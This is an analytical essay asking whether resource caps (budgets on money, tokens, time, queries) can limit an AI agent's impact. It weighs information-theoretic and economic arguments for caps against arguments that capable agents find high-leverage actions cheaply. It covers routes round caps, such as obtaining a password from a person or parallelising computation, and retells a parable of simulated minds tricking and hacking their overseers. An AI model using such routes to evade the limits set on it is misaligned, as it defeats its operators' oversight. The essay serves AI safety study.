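# Does finding high-leverage actions use up resources that a cap could limit?

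## What a resource cap limits and what finding an action costs

A resource cap, or budget, is a fixed limit on what an artificial agent may use while it pursues a goal. It can limit money, energy, computation, time, queries to other systems, or the number of actions the agent takes. For example, an operator sets a cap by giving a trading program $1,000 or by shutting off an AI assistant after an hour. Caps interest AI safety researchers because they might keep an agent's effects small even when its goal is bad.

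Whether a resource cap limits an agent's impact depends on how large an effect the agent can get from few resources, and on how many resources it must use to find an action with that effect. An email that persuades an administrator to give away a password takes almost no resources to send, but the sender may have needed weeks to learn whom to write to and what to say. People who expect caps to work cite this preparation, while those who doubt it answer that an able enough sender might need only minutes.

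### Why limit spending instead of goals

In economics, a principal–agent problem arises when one party acts for another, has interests of its own, and knows things the other does not. John Danaher, in a summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, gives the example of a house buyer who sends someone to view houses and cannot tell how many that person viewed. The book he was summarising, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), treats controlling advanced AI as a harder case of the same problem, with engineers as the principal and the AI as the agent. Bostrom divides the remedies into capability control, which limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. A resource cap is a form of capability control, and an operator can set one without knowing the agent's goals.

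A resource cap would also constrain almost any agent if Alexander Turner is right. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he expects capable agents to seek large amounts of resources whatever their goals are, because each extra bit of time, security or computing power slightly raises the chance of success. His example is a theorem prover that turns the Earth into computing hardware to be as sure as possible of settling a conjecture.

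The alternative, checking an agent's behaviour in advance, is not always possible. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that when a language model can run programs on a general-purpose computer, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the agent will run a dangerous one. The question becomes decidable if there are finite limits on the agent's memory, the size of the values it stores and the running time of its tools, provided that one can tell whether any given program is dangerous. Even then, checking can be impractical. If an agent's memory holds ten entries, each a number up to 1,000, a tester who can only observe the agent's choices must, in the worst case, examine about 10^30 memory states.

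Franco and Gershenson also write that "capping the agent does nothing for behavioral danger". They mean that infinitely many programs behave identically to any given harmful program, and that limiting the agent does not help a filter recognise them. Limiting the length and running time of the harmful programs too makes a perfect filter possible, but that filter misses copies that run too slowly on the particular computer in question. These theorems are about recognising harm, and they don't establish how much harm a capped agent can do, which is what a cap is meant to limit.

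One could also try to limit the agent's effects directly. Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) aims for an AI that changes the world very little, so that many otherwise unsafe goals become safe even for a very powerful system. But "very little" is hard to define. According to Naiff and Goel's *Low-impact agency* (2023), the agent needs a default world to compare with, a measure of the difference, and a model that predicts what its action will do. Each is hard to specify. For instance, an AI might calculate that it has slightly unbalanced the Earth and that the planets' orbits will shift noticeably within a billion years. If impact were measured by mass displaced, this would count as far larger than killing everyone.

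An operator can enforce a resource cap by metering dollars or joules, without a theory of which changes matter. But the meter measures the resources the agent uses, not the effects the operator cares about.

### Early proposals

The idea of limiting an AI's resources appeared early in online discussion of AI risk. One commenter observed that an obstacle can increase the resources an AI uses to reach even a modest goal. The commenter therefore suggested limiting the resources themselves: no more than 10 kilograms of matter, no more than 10 megajoules of energy, no human lives, and nothing with a market value above $1,000. The commenter conceded that the AI might think of something to use up that wasn't on the list.

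Bostrom discusses a different sort of limit, "stunting", which restricts an AI's intellect or information, for example by running it on slow hardware, giving it little memory, or feeding it data from one narrow field. Restricting data is less reliable than it looks, because a strong reasoner can draw broad conclusions from data nominally about peptide chemistry. Too little stunting leaves an AI clever enough to overcome the handicap, and the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13* says it may be hard to stunt an AI enough to avoid danger and still have something useful.

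A later forum post, *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, guesses that 64 kibibytes of machine code could hold a program that trains and runs a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. If so, limiting program size would offer little protection, and the post asks instead whether any computer is small and slow enough for people to feel somewhat safe.

The forum proposal's caps, set in kilograms and dollars, restrict what an AI does in the world, while slow hardware and scarce memory restrict how much it can think. Much of the disagreement about caps comes from treating these two kinds of limit as the same.

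### The argument in four steps

Impact here means the size of the change an agent causes, measured on whatever scale the case allows, such as money lost, people reached or steps of a task completed. An action's leverage is its impact divided by the resources spent carrying it out, and a high-leverage action has a very large ratio. The systems analyst Donella Meadows used the related term "leverage points" for places in a company, an economy or an ecosystem "where a small shift in one thing can produce big changes in everything". Search cost is the computation, observation and time spent finding an action, and it excludes the resources spent carrying the action out.

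With those terms the argument runs as follows.

1. The cap. Suppose that no action has a leverage above 10 and that the effects of separate actions simply add up. An agent with a budget of 100 units can then cause an impact of at most 1,000, whatever it wants. In general, if L is the highest leverage available and B the budget, impact cannot exceed L × B.

2. The objection. L may be enormous. The stolen password is one case, and Meadows lists the stock images of folklore, such as the magic password and the silver bullet. A limit on spending then puts no useful limit on impact. Spending and impact can come apart in the other direction too: as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes, extra resources do not necessarily increase an AI system's harmful influence, since they may be irrelevant to the task or may improve monitoring.

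3. The reply. High-leverage actions are rare, and nothing labels them, so the agent must look for them. In a version of her essay in The Solutions Journal, Meadows admits to having no quick formula for finding leverage points in complex systems: "Give me a few months or years, and I'll figure it out." If the budget has to pay for the looking as well as the doing, an agent on a small budget will usually fail to find such an action. The cap therefore still limits impact in expectation.

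4. The rejoinder. The price of finding an action depends on who is looking. An agent with more skill or better prior knowledge may go almost straight to it. Meadows supplies an example for this side as well. Her teacher Jay Forrester used to say, as she recalls in Nonprofit Quarterly's *places to intervene in a system* (2015), a reprint of her 1997 article, that people know intuitively where leverage points are. She adds elsewhere that they too often push them in the wrong direction, which suggests that knowing where to act and knowing how to act may have different prices.

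Both sides can agree that small acts sometimes have huge effects. They disagree about how much a given agent must search to find such an act. Meadows's remarks describe a human consultant working on companies and cities, so they illustrate the two positions but don't show how many resources an AI system would need for the search.

### What search consumes

Searching for high-leverage actions uses computation, observations and time. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes agents in general, human or artificial, as having limited information, computation and time. Such an agent generally cannot compute the best plan over all possible futures, so it settles for one that looks adequate. Deciding how to divide its effort also uses some of its computation.

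Computation covers reasoning, calculation and simulation. For a language model, the amount of computation depends largely on the number of tokens, the word pieces that the model reads and writes. Observations are facts the agent gets from outside, through a web search, a database query or an experiment. Computation and observation both take time.

An agent can partly substitute one of these resources for another. In Bostrom's peptide example, the reasoner uses computation in place of observations by thinking harder about the data it already has. Extra hardware can also save time, since a thousand processors can test a thousand independent possibilities in about the time one processor needs to test one. A one-hour limit therefore does little to restrict an agent unless the number of processors is also fixed.

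A cap restrains search only where the search draws on the thing the cap counts.

| The cap counts | Effect on performing actions | Effect on search by reasoning | Effect on search by inquiry or trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Limits actions that cost money | None, unless the agent pays for its own computation | Limits only observations that cost money |
| Energy | Limits energy-hungry actions | None, unless the meter includes the agent's computer | Limits energy-hungry experiments |
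| Actions | Limits their number | None | Limits it if each query or trial counts as an action |
| Tokens | Slight: a harmful message can be short | Limits it directly | Limits how many results the agent can read |
| Time | Limits slow actions | Limits it if the hardware is fixed | Limits it if trials cannot run side by side |

The forum proposal's 10-megajoule cap limits the AI's thinking as well as its actions only if it includes the electricity for the AI's own computer. That much energy would run a 400-watt processor for about seven hours. If the cap covers only the work the AI does in the outside world, the AI can think indefinitely about how best to spend its $1,000.

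Developers cap today's agents out of a more mundane worry, that the agents will overspend. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) describe a team whose agents got stuck asking each other for clarification in late 2025, ran unnoticed for eleven days and produced a $47,000 bill. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets. Ye and Tan propose a contract that limits each resource separately, for example to 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, 10 rounds of work and $5 of external cost, and ends the run as soon as the agent exhausts any one of them. They distinguish the size of the input from the resources used to handle it, because a short request can set off a great deal of reasoning, which is where the agent searches for actions. All eight agent frameworks they compare let developers limit the number of rounds and set a timeout, and seven fully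 support token limits. A limit on rounds alone still lets the agent think at length within each round.

The test set-up in *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) has a budget that does cover search. The agent gets one graphics processor, eight processor cores, 64 gigabytes of memory and internet access. Its budget for language model calls includes the calls that power the agent itself, so every token it uses to deliberate leaves fewer for the work. Calculations on the graphics processor and reading on the web can fall outside that budget, but they count against a separate time budget, and the run stops when either budget runs out. Such limits also have to stay in force, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that the restrictions present at the start of a deployment are incomplete evidence about which boundaries will hold later.

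### A million actions and a thousand tests

Suppose an agent has a million possible actions, one with a huge effect and the rest with small ones. Each action costs $1 to perform, and the agent may perform only one. Before acting, it can test a thousand of them. Each test, which might be a calculation or a simulation, shows whether an action is the exceptional one without carrying it out.

The $1 spending limit doesn't help here, because the exceptional action costs the same as all the others. With unlimited testing, the agent always finds it. The limit of a thousand tests protects the operator, but how well depends on what the agent knows beforehand. An agent with no information about where to look has about one chance in a thousand of finding the exceptional action. An agent that can already narrow the million actions to the right thousand is certain to find it within the same limit.

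A cap would be less effective in many real cases than in this example, which has only one exceptional action and lets the agent play only once. It would be more effective in cases where tests can err or use resources beyond the allowance.

A limit "in expectation" is a limit on the average impact over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the exceptional action has an impact of 1,000,000 and every other action has an impact of 1. For the agent with no clue, the expected impact is about 1,000 under the thousand-test cap, compared with 1,000,000 if it can test without limit. The cap doesn't lower the worst case, meaning the highest impact any run can have, because the agent could still find the exceptional action within its thousand tests and have an impact of 1,000,000.

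Averages are common in this field. In their review of proposed measures of low impact, Naiff and Goel write several as expected values, including the expected size of the largest change across a long list of features of the world. But an average of 1,000 may not reassure an operator who could not survive the one run in a thousand, and such a run becomes likely once enough agents try.

The average of 1,000 also assumes that the agent has no idea where to look, whereas the bound L × B in the first step of the argument holds for any agent, whatever its goals and however clever it is. An operator who relies on the average doesn't need to know the agent's goals but does have to estimate how much it knows.

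## The case that finding leverage uses up the budget

The case for caps is strongest when the agent has no idea where to look, because a proof can then show how little a search budget can achieve. Supporters of caps also have to argue that much of the difficulty remains when the agent is capable and the world has patterns to exploit. They can draw on control theory, the limits of prediction and economics, but each covers only some kinds of search and action.

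### Blind search

Suppose exactly one of N possible actions has a huge effect, and each action is equally likely to be that one. The agent may run T tests, each of which shows whether a single action is the one with the huge effect. Then the chance that the tests find it is at most T/N.

To see why, suppose first that the agent makes no random choices. Until it finds the target, every test gives the same answer, no, wherever the target is. The T actions it will test while the answers are no therefore form a list that is fixed in advance. The agent finds the target only if the target is on that list, which covers at most T of the N equally likely places, so the chance is at most T/N. An agent that makes random choices is in effect picking one of many such lists. Each list gives a chance of at most T/N, so the average over them is also at most T/N.

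In the earlier example, with a million actions and a thousand tests, the limit is 0.1%. If all the tests fail, the agent can still perform an untested action as a guess, which raises its overall chance to 0.1001%.

Intelligence and computing power don't appear in the formula, so an agent that thinks for a year between tests has the same 0.1% chance. Splitting the tests among several agents doesn't help either. *Raven* (2026), an EverMind AI paper on coordinating AI agents, notes that an agent with fewer queries than hiding places cannot be sure of finding every target, and neither can a team with the same total information budget. The operator does have to cap the team's total, though, because ten agents with a thousand tests each have up to a 1% chance between them.

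The bound weakens quickly if the set-up changes. If a thousand of the million actions are exceptional, a thousand tests find at least one of them about 63% of the time. If a test can cover many actions at once, showing whether the target is in a given half of the list, the agent needs only 20 tests, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one action.

So the number of tests matters less than how much the agent learns from each one. *The Agent Capability Problem* (Lutati, 2025) gives a formula for the resources a search uses: the bits needed to identify a solution, divided by the bits gained per action, times the resources used per action. Picking out one action in a million takes about 20 bits. Testing a single action yields about 0.00002 bits on average, because the answer is almost certain to be no, while asking which half of the actions contains the solution yields a full bit.

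Lutati proves that his formula never overstates the expected resource use, but he assumes that each action teaches the agent less than the one before. In blind search, each test teaches slightly more, since each failure leaves fewer candidates. The formula then gives about 930,000 tests, while the true average is about 500,000. He also writes that rare solutions require more information, but under his definition the number of bits needed falls towards zero as solutions get rarer.

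He also tested the idea on a standard puzzle, colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. On 15-point networks with the lower of two densities of links, a random search tried 47.4 partial colourings on average. A simple rule, which starts with the most connected point, needed 18.6, and a search guided by Lutati's estimate needed 18.3. In 750 puzzles the estimate never exceeded the number of partial colourings actually tried, but this is weak support, because his average prediction for each size of network equals the number of points, and no method can colour 15 points in fewer than 15 steps. It is more useful to know that the simple rule cut the search by about 60%. The case for caps depends on real high-leverage actions being more like the million-action example than like this puzzle.

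### What an observation can buy

Control theory studies how to steer a process, such as the temperature of a furnace, towards a desired state. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd proved a limit on what a controller gains by observing the process before it acts. They measure uncertainty as entropy, in bits. A process that is equally likely to be in any of 32 states has 5 bits of entropy, and a process whose state is certain has none.

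A blind controller does the same thing whatever the state of the process, like someone pulling a hand brake. Let R be the largest reduction in entropy that any blind action can achieve, and let I be the information the controller's choice of action carries about the state, also in bits. The theorem is

entropy before − entropy after ≤ R + I.

In other words, each bit the controller learns is worth at most one extra bit of reduction.

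The proof groups the possible cases by the action the controller chooses. Within each group the action is always the same, so the controller is acting blindly on a narrower range of states and removes at most R bits. Observing had already narrowed the range by I bits on average. Someone who knows the action is therefore left with uncertainty of at least the original entropy minus I minus R. Someone who doesn't know the action is at least as uncertain, which gives the inequality.

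Touchette and Lloyd's longer *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* makes explicit that R has to be the best blind result across all starting distributions of states. The inequality can fail if one calculates R only from the actual starting distribution.

Their simplest example is a switch that is equally likely to be on or off, with a controller that can either leave it or flip it. A blind controller gains nothing, because flipping an unknown switch leaves it unknown. A controller that looks first can always turn the switch off. It learns one bit and removes one bit of uncertainty, the most the theorem allows.

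*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a guide to the theorem, uses a guessing game in which partial knowledge helps much less than full knowledge. A computer picks a secret string of five binary digits, and the player enters a string. If the two match, the computer prints 00000, and otherwise it prints its own string. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible. A blind player can lower the output's entropy from 5 bits to 4.94. Seeing one digit lowers it to 4.85, seeing four lowers it to 2.83, and seeing all five lowers it to zero. Most of the benefit comes from the last digits, so a player whose budget runs out early gains little. This favours caps wherever finding leverage is like this game.

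The theorem is narrower than the argument people want to build on it. It limits how far the controller can reduce uncertainty, but a bit of uncertainty can matter a great deal or hardly at all. Knowing a short password, for example, can matter far more than its length in bits suggests. The theorem also puts no limit on R. Some actions work whatever the state of the world, and destructive ones often do. A fire, for example, leaves many different buildings in much the same condition. An agent that already knows of such an action needs no observations to use it.

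The theorem also doesn't cover thinking, since it compares controllers that already know what each action does and doesn't count the effort of working that out. It therefore supports a cap on queries or sensors more than a cap on tokens. It covers only one round of looking and acting. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the many-round version very weak, because it guarantees only that some strategy obeys the limit, so a particular strategy might exceed it.

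A related theorem, from the Alignment Forum post *Do-Divergence*, bears more directly on whether an agent can bring about a particular event. It compares an agent's results with those it would get by taking the same mix of actions while ignoring its observations. The difference between the two distributions of results, measured in bits, cannot exceed the information that the agent's observations and actions share. The post applies this to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules by opening and closing a door. To gather n molecules on one side, the demon needs at least n bits of information about them.

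So if the blind version of an agent would cause some event one time in a million, an agent that causes it every time needs about 20 bits of information, and one that causes it half the time needs about 9. In the million-action example, a thousand tests supply about 0.02 bits on average. This is close to what supporters of caps want to claim, that making an unlikely outcome likely uses up information.

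The theorem leaves a gap because it only limits how much using information can change an agent's results. An agent that always takes the same devastating action uses no information, so its blind version does just as much damage. The operator therefore still has to know that the agent's blind behaviour is harmless.

*Goal directed optimisation requires information* also adapts Touchette and Lloyd's theorem from reducing uncertainty to reaching a goal, which requires a correction term.

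### Keeping an unstable process under control

Some processes go out of control unless the controller keeps observing them. Suppose a controller is balancing a pole on one hand, and any error in the pole's position doubles every second. If the controller knows the position to within 1 centimetre, a second later it knows it only to within 2. One bit of information, identifying which half of that range the pole is in, brings the uncertainty back to 1 centimetre. With less than one bit per second, the uncertainty grows without limit.

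This is the simplest case of the data-rate theorem. *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels* (Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg, 2003) gives the general form, which covers processes with several independent directions in which errors grow. Keeping such a process stable takes more bits per step than the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the growth factors. An error that grows eightfold each step adds three bits to that sum, and one that doubles adds one.

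Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, worked out what happens when random disturbances hit the process and every message must come from the same fixed list. If errors grow by less than a factor of two per step, a list of two messages is enough, which is one bit. If they exactly double, the controller needs three messages. (If the length of the messages can vary, the logarithm is enough on average, as earlier work by Nair and Evans showed.)

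In Kostina and colleagues' one-bit method, the sensor usually reports only whether the error is positive or negative. Occasionally it reports whether the error is still within the expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops acting and checks larger and larger ranges until it finds the error again. When no disturbance is larger than B, a simpler version without these checks eventually keeps the error below B/(1 − a/2), where a is the factor by which errors grow each step. That is 4B if errors grow by 50% each step, and 20B if they grow by 90%.

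An agent that wants lasting control over something unstable has to keep using resources to gather information about it, so a budget that covers only an hour of watching allows only an hour of control. This limits any plan that depends on keeping a market, a crowd or a machine in an unnatural state.

But the minimum amount of information required is very small. Balancing the pole for an hour takes at least 3,600 bits, about as much data as 450 characters of plain text. A real agent may read far more than that to extract the bits it needs, and the theorem gives no estimate of how much more.

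The theorem also applies only to keeping a system stable. *On the complexity of linear systems* (2023) says that it and related results deal with sending information for "the singular purpose of system stabilization". An agent that wants the pole to fall needs no information, since it only has to let go. When harm comes from letting an unstable process run away, the data-rate theorem sets a minimum information rate for the people trying to prevent the harm but not for the agent causing it.

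### Plans that depend on a distant future

The errors in the pole example grow because the process is unstable. In a chaotic process, errors grow this way almost everywhere, so prediction fails along with control. If errors double each step, a measurement accurate to one part in a thousand is useless after about 10 steps. Making the measurement a thousand times more accurate adds only about 10 steps. More computation can make better use of the available measurements, but it can't replace the missing precision. Computer simulations of the weather, for example, beat historical averages for only about ten days, after which they are no longer useful.

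In a chaotic system, a very small change can eventually make an enormous difference, so plenty of actions have huge effects for the resources they use. But an agent that can't predict the effects can't tell these actions from the rest. It may still cause a huge effect by accident, and a cap on search won't prevent that.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman apply this reasoning to AI in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, arguing against the fear that an AI system will outmanoeuvre humanity through clever long-term strategy. Their central claim is that there are "diminishing returns to information-processing skills with longer horizons." In the short term, a better model with more data predicts much better than a simple one. As the horizon lengthens, both get worse, until the better model does no better than a rule of thumb. Intelligence helps most on questions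 that are neither trivial nor hopeless.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Much of the error in forecasting elections and other political events comes from chance, so they predict that AI will not do much better there than trained teams of people.

Barak and Edelman infer from Swedish army entrance examinations that raw information processing matters less for long-range decisions than for medicine or law. Doctors averaged 7.4 on the cognitive tests, while chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7 and members of parliament 6.4. The executives earned about three times as much as the doctors.

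This evidence is weak. Companies also choose executives for charisma, connections and ambition, and choosing for those traits lowers the average test score even if intelligence helps at every level. The scores cover only the human range of intelligence, too. Barak and Edelman reply to the first objection in a footnote. Given how much executives earn, they doubt that companies are generally failing to hire cleverer people who would do the job better.

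Another of their arguments is about how much trial and error a search takes. Suppose an agent learns by trial and gets feedback only at the end of a long plan. If each step might lead to a dead end, the share of attempts that teach the agent anything shrinks exponentially with the length of the plan. With a 10% chance of failure at each step, about one attempt in 200 gets through 50 steps. An agent in the real world also can't go back to an earlier point and try again, as a chess program can.

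The arithmetic is right for plans of that kind, though Barak and Edelman wrote when this sort of training, reinforcement learning, had seen little success outside games. Developers now routinely use it to train language models on multi-step tasks. Many of those tasks end with a test that a computer can run repeatedly, but taking over a company doesn't.

An agent can also avoid long predictions by acting, observing the result and correcting its course, as a good pinball player keeps the ball where the next shot is easy. Supporters of caps can fairly reply that observing and correcting use the budget. Touchette and Lloyd analyze a chaotic process whose uncertainty grows under every setting available to the controller. A controller can't stop that growth without observing the process, and it must gain at least as many bits per step as the uncertainty grows under the mildest setting. But these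 are again small numbers of bits, and whether an agent could use them to steer a real chaotic system with tiny pushes is a separate question.

Some important processes also don't seem chaotic in the relevant sense. Economic growth has continued for centuries without becoming erratic. An agent can expect money or computing power to be useful later without making a detailed forecast.

The larger problem for supporters of caps is that Barak and Edelman's argument leaves out the actions that worry their opponents most. They expect AI to surpass people at hacking, which they group with engineering, where results come soon and can be checked. Stealing an administrator's password takes effect within minutes, so chaos offers little protection against it. One reader commented under their essay that an AI would need to find only one strategy that people can't match, so Barak and Edelman would have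 to rule out every such strategy.

Barak and Edelman's argument, which isn't about resource caps, helps the case for caps less than it seems to. If more thinking doesn't improve a long-range plan, an unlimited token budget wouldn't make the agent much better at long-range planning, and a cap would add little. The cap matters for problems where thinking does help, and Barak and Edelman expect AI to be powerful on those problems.

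### Opportunities that others have already taken

Economists have a different reason to doubt that cheap, powerful actions are easy to find. If a small outlay could bring a large gain, someone would probably have spent the money already. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explain why this can't be completely true. If market prices reflected everything that anyone could find out, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would pay for it, and prices would stop reflecting what research finds. In their model's equilibrium, traders who pay for information do just as well, after that expense, as traders who don't.

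Some opportunities therefore remain, but finding them costs about as much as they are worth. Suppose that researching a company costs $2,000 and earns $10,000 when few people do it. More people will do the research until it earns only about $2,000. An agent with a budget of $500 can't afford the research, even if the trade itself would cost only $100. This is probably the best reason to expect search to use up the budget for an action that many capable people would like to take, because it applies even when the search isn't blind, as long as others have searched too.

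However, the balance depends on what research costs the people already in the market. An agent that can do the same research for $20 can easily afford it and keep nearly all of the profit, at least until its competitors have similar tools. The argument is therefore weaker for an agent that can search much more cheaply than everyone else, which is the kind opponents of caps have in mind.

It also protects less against an agent that wants to do damage, because rivals remove only the opportunities they want to use. Thieves work hard to find a flaw that lets them move money out of a bank, and once they use it, the bank has a strong reason to repair it. A flaw that only lets an intruder erase records earns most thieves nothing, so fewer of them look for it.

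The difference isn't absolute. Criminals who demand ransoms profit from destruction, and some governments and terrorists want destruction for its own sake. Owners also look for weaknesses in their own property, but they have the least reason to look when the losses would fall mostly on other people, as they might after an attack on a small supplier that many hospitals depend on.

When a profitable opportunity has lasted a long time in a competitive market, it is reasonable to infer that finding it takes a lot of resources. The same inference doesn't work for a purely destructive opportunity, which may be easy to find but have lasted because nobody looked for it.

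## The case that capable agents find leverage cheaply

Opponents of caps can accept the arithmetic of blind search because they doubt that a capable agent searches blindly. They think a few bits of the right information, or a little well-aimed computation, can have a disproportionately large effect. If so, a cap low enough to prevent such effects would also keep the agent from doing its job.

### A 50-bit password

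Touchette and Lloyd's limit concerns uncertainty and may not carry over to control. If it did, each bit learned would give an agent at most one more bit of control over what happens. An agent that can set one switch to on or off has one bit of control in this sense, and an agent that can set ten switches has ten.

An online discussion of this idea produced a counterexample. An agent sends a million-bit message down a line, along with its guess at a 50-bit password. The message comes out unchanged if the guess is right, but only zeros come out if it is wrong.

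There are 2^50 possible passwords, about 1.1 quadrillion. An agent that doesn't know the password gets through once in 2^50 attempts, so on average it controls a million divided by 2^50 bits of the output, or about a billionth of a bit. An agent that knows the password controls all million bits. Learning 50 bits multiplies the agent's control by 2^50 and adds almost a million bits of control, or 20,000 for each bit learned. A longer message behind the same password would make the gain larger still, so the value of a piece of information has no fixed relation to its length.

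This doesn't contradict the *Do-Divergence* theorem. An agent guessing blindly opens the line one time in 2^50, and an agent with the password opens it every time. The theorem allows exactly that difference for 50 bits of information. It limits how unlikely an event the agent can bring about, but not how large the event's consequences are.

As in the five-digit guessing game, an agent that knows only part of the password controls much less. An agent that knows 40 of the 50 bits controls just under 1,000 bits of output on average, and one that knows 49 controls 500,000, so learning the last bit adds as much control as learning all the others.

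An agent rarely has to uncover a password piece by piece, though. Guessing a 50-bit password would take about 560 trillion attempts on average, which is hopeless on a line that shuts down after three wrong guesses. But the password is only ten characters drawn from a set of 32 symbols, and somebody may have written it in a file or might give it to a plausible caller. The agent needs only enough budget for the route that uses the fewest resources, and that amount may have nothing to do with the number of possible passwords. An agent that understands people and organisations well will see more of these routes.

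The example depends on the world containing a lock of this kind. Another participant in the discussion explored that condition by modeling the whole world as a string of bits changed by a fixed series of simple operations. Each operation checks two positions in the string and, depending on their values, swaps the contents of two others. To use these operations, the agent has to know which positions they touch. In a world of a million bits, naming one position takes 20 bits, so describing one operation takes 80. Describing a thousand unrelated operations takes 80,000 bits, far more than the thousand bits of control they give. But if the thousand operations follow a regular pattern, the agent can describe them all with four starting positions and a count, which takes about 90 bits.

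In this model, an agent gets great leverage from little knowledge only because the rules are regular and already contain a lock, neither of which the agent can choose. If it doesn't know some of the rules, those rules gradually scramble the positions it cares about, and its useful knowledge decays exponentially.

Another objection in the same discussion was that a thief who takes over a rich player's account in an online game uses much more than the login details, including knowledge of how the game works. That is true, but it doesn't help the operator much, because a cap doesn't limit the use of what the agent already knew when the cap was applied.

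The password argument is therefore strongest for systems that people have built, such as banks, computer networks and chains of command. These systems let a small secret control a great deal because that is convenient for the people meant to hold it. The argument is weaker for a forest or the weather, which nobody designed to be controlled this way.

### What a capable mind could infer from little data

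An agent also has to learn the facts it needs, and a cap on queries or sensors limits how much it can observe. Eliezer Yudkowsky's parable *That Alien Message* (2008) is about how little a capable enough mind might need to observe.

In the story, the average human has an IQ of 140. Stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. The pattern stops after a month and a half, having delivered 4,194,304 bits. Scientists study it for ten years and conclude that it may be a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. A second picture confirms this, and a third lets them correct their laws of motion for that universe. Eventually people realise that they live in a simulation run by beings who are slow and not very clever. They study the beings' psychology, persuade them to grant internet access, break into their computers and trick someone into mixing chemicals that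 assemble into tiny machines. This takes humanity half a billion years, which is three days for the beings outside.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that there is a limit, since an extra bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, but he complains that people assume any limit is near what they are used to. The message in his story has 4,194,304 bits. If each bit halved the possibilities, together they would single out one among a number with about 1.26 million digits. The message is highly repetitive, so the scientists learn much less from it than that.

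The humans' speed matters more for caps than the apple does. They think about 60 billion times as fast as the beings outside, so a three-day limit on the outside clock leaves them half a billion years to plan. Yudkowsky's story is a good argument against capping only time or data, but not against capping computation, because the humans succeed by doing an enormous amount of it. His theoretical ideal, Solomonoff induction, considers every explanation that a computer could run and favours the simpler ones, and he notes that it would take infinite computing power.

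The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, disputes the claim about the apple. He grants that a superintelligence would learn a great deal from the first few frames. Two frames of a slightly turning apple might show that there are solid objects in three dimensions, and a third would make acceleration visible. After that, new frames quickly become less informative, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

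The frames also don't contain the evidence needed to identify the right theory of gravity. Under Newton's law, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 trillionths of a newton, which would move each of them about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's own figure is about a tenth of that, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a specially built balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts to measure such a force.

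Other theories fit the frames just as well. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might simply pull on everything equally. Newton's explanation requires a body that is out of view and about 10^25 times as massive as anything in the picture. The evidence that favours Einstein over Newton is even subtler. Mercury's orbit, for instance, drifts from Newton's prediction by about a hundredth of a degree per century. Near the end of the essay, titotal also reveals that its pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made by programs that contained neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's.

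Some readers sided with Yudkowsky because the equations of modern physics might fit in a kilobyte, while a few pictures hold megabytes. Others answered that an explanation of the pictures must also describe the camera, the planet and the apple, which takes far more information than the equations do.

Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky says only that a superintelligence would be considering general relativity, perhaps behind Newton's theory. titotal asks what the superintelligence would have good reason to believe, because only that would help it achieve anything. titotal's question is more useful for thinking about caps, because an agent with a thousand theories that fit its data still has to find out which to act on, and a cap on observations can prevent that.

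But the apple-watcher starts with no knowledge, and titotal concedes that a real advanced AI wouldn't be nearly so constrained. A language model's training data already includes accounts of Cavendish's experiment. A cap on observations restrains the model mainly when its plan depends on a fact missing from that data, such as a password that an administrator changed this morning.

### Good enough answers to hard problems

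A more general reason to think that search uses a lot of resources is that many planning problems become enormously harder as they grow. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is a standard example. Suppose the work doubles with each added city. A computer that can just manage 50 cities will manage only about 60 with a thousand times the computing power. Ramez Naam and Nathan Myhrvold have used arguments of this kind to doubt that AI will become overwhelmingly powerful. If even a much better agent can solve only slightly larger problems, it should gain only slightly larger rewards.

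In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern rejects nearly all the premises of this argument, starting with the premise that the agent needs an exact answer. The explosive growth applies to methods that always find the best route, even in the worst case. Typical cases are often easier, and approximate answers are easier still. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Most of the effort goes into the last fraction of a percent, which an agent can usually do without.

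An agent can also replace a hard problem with an easier one. A warehouse robot can follow lines painted on the floor if it can't navigate as well as a person. Gwern's richest example comes from Edward Snowden's leaks about the US National Security Agency. Instead of solving the mathematical problems that protect encrypted messages, the agency intercepted computers in the post, tapped cables between data centres, and obtained keys through legal orders or break-ins. In the password example, the agent likewise avoids 560 trillion guesses by asking somebody for the password.

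Approximation helps only when a nearly right answer has nearly the same effect. A travelling salesman tour that is 0.05% too long is almost as good as the shortest one, but a password with one wrong character doesn't work at all. This is a difficulty for opponents of caps, because the problems that give the most leverage when solved are often the least tolerant of small errors. For these problems, opponents have to argue that an agent can change the problem, for example by looking for a written copy of the password instead of guessing it. Whether that works depends on the case, since there may be no written copy.

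Gwern also argues that better code and specialised chips can make the same method hundreds of times faster or more. This weakens a cap on time or money, since the agent gets more thinking for each second or dollar. It has much less effect on a cap on tokens.

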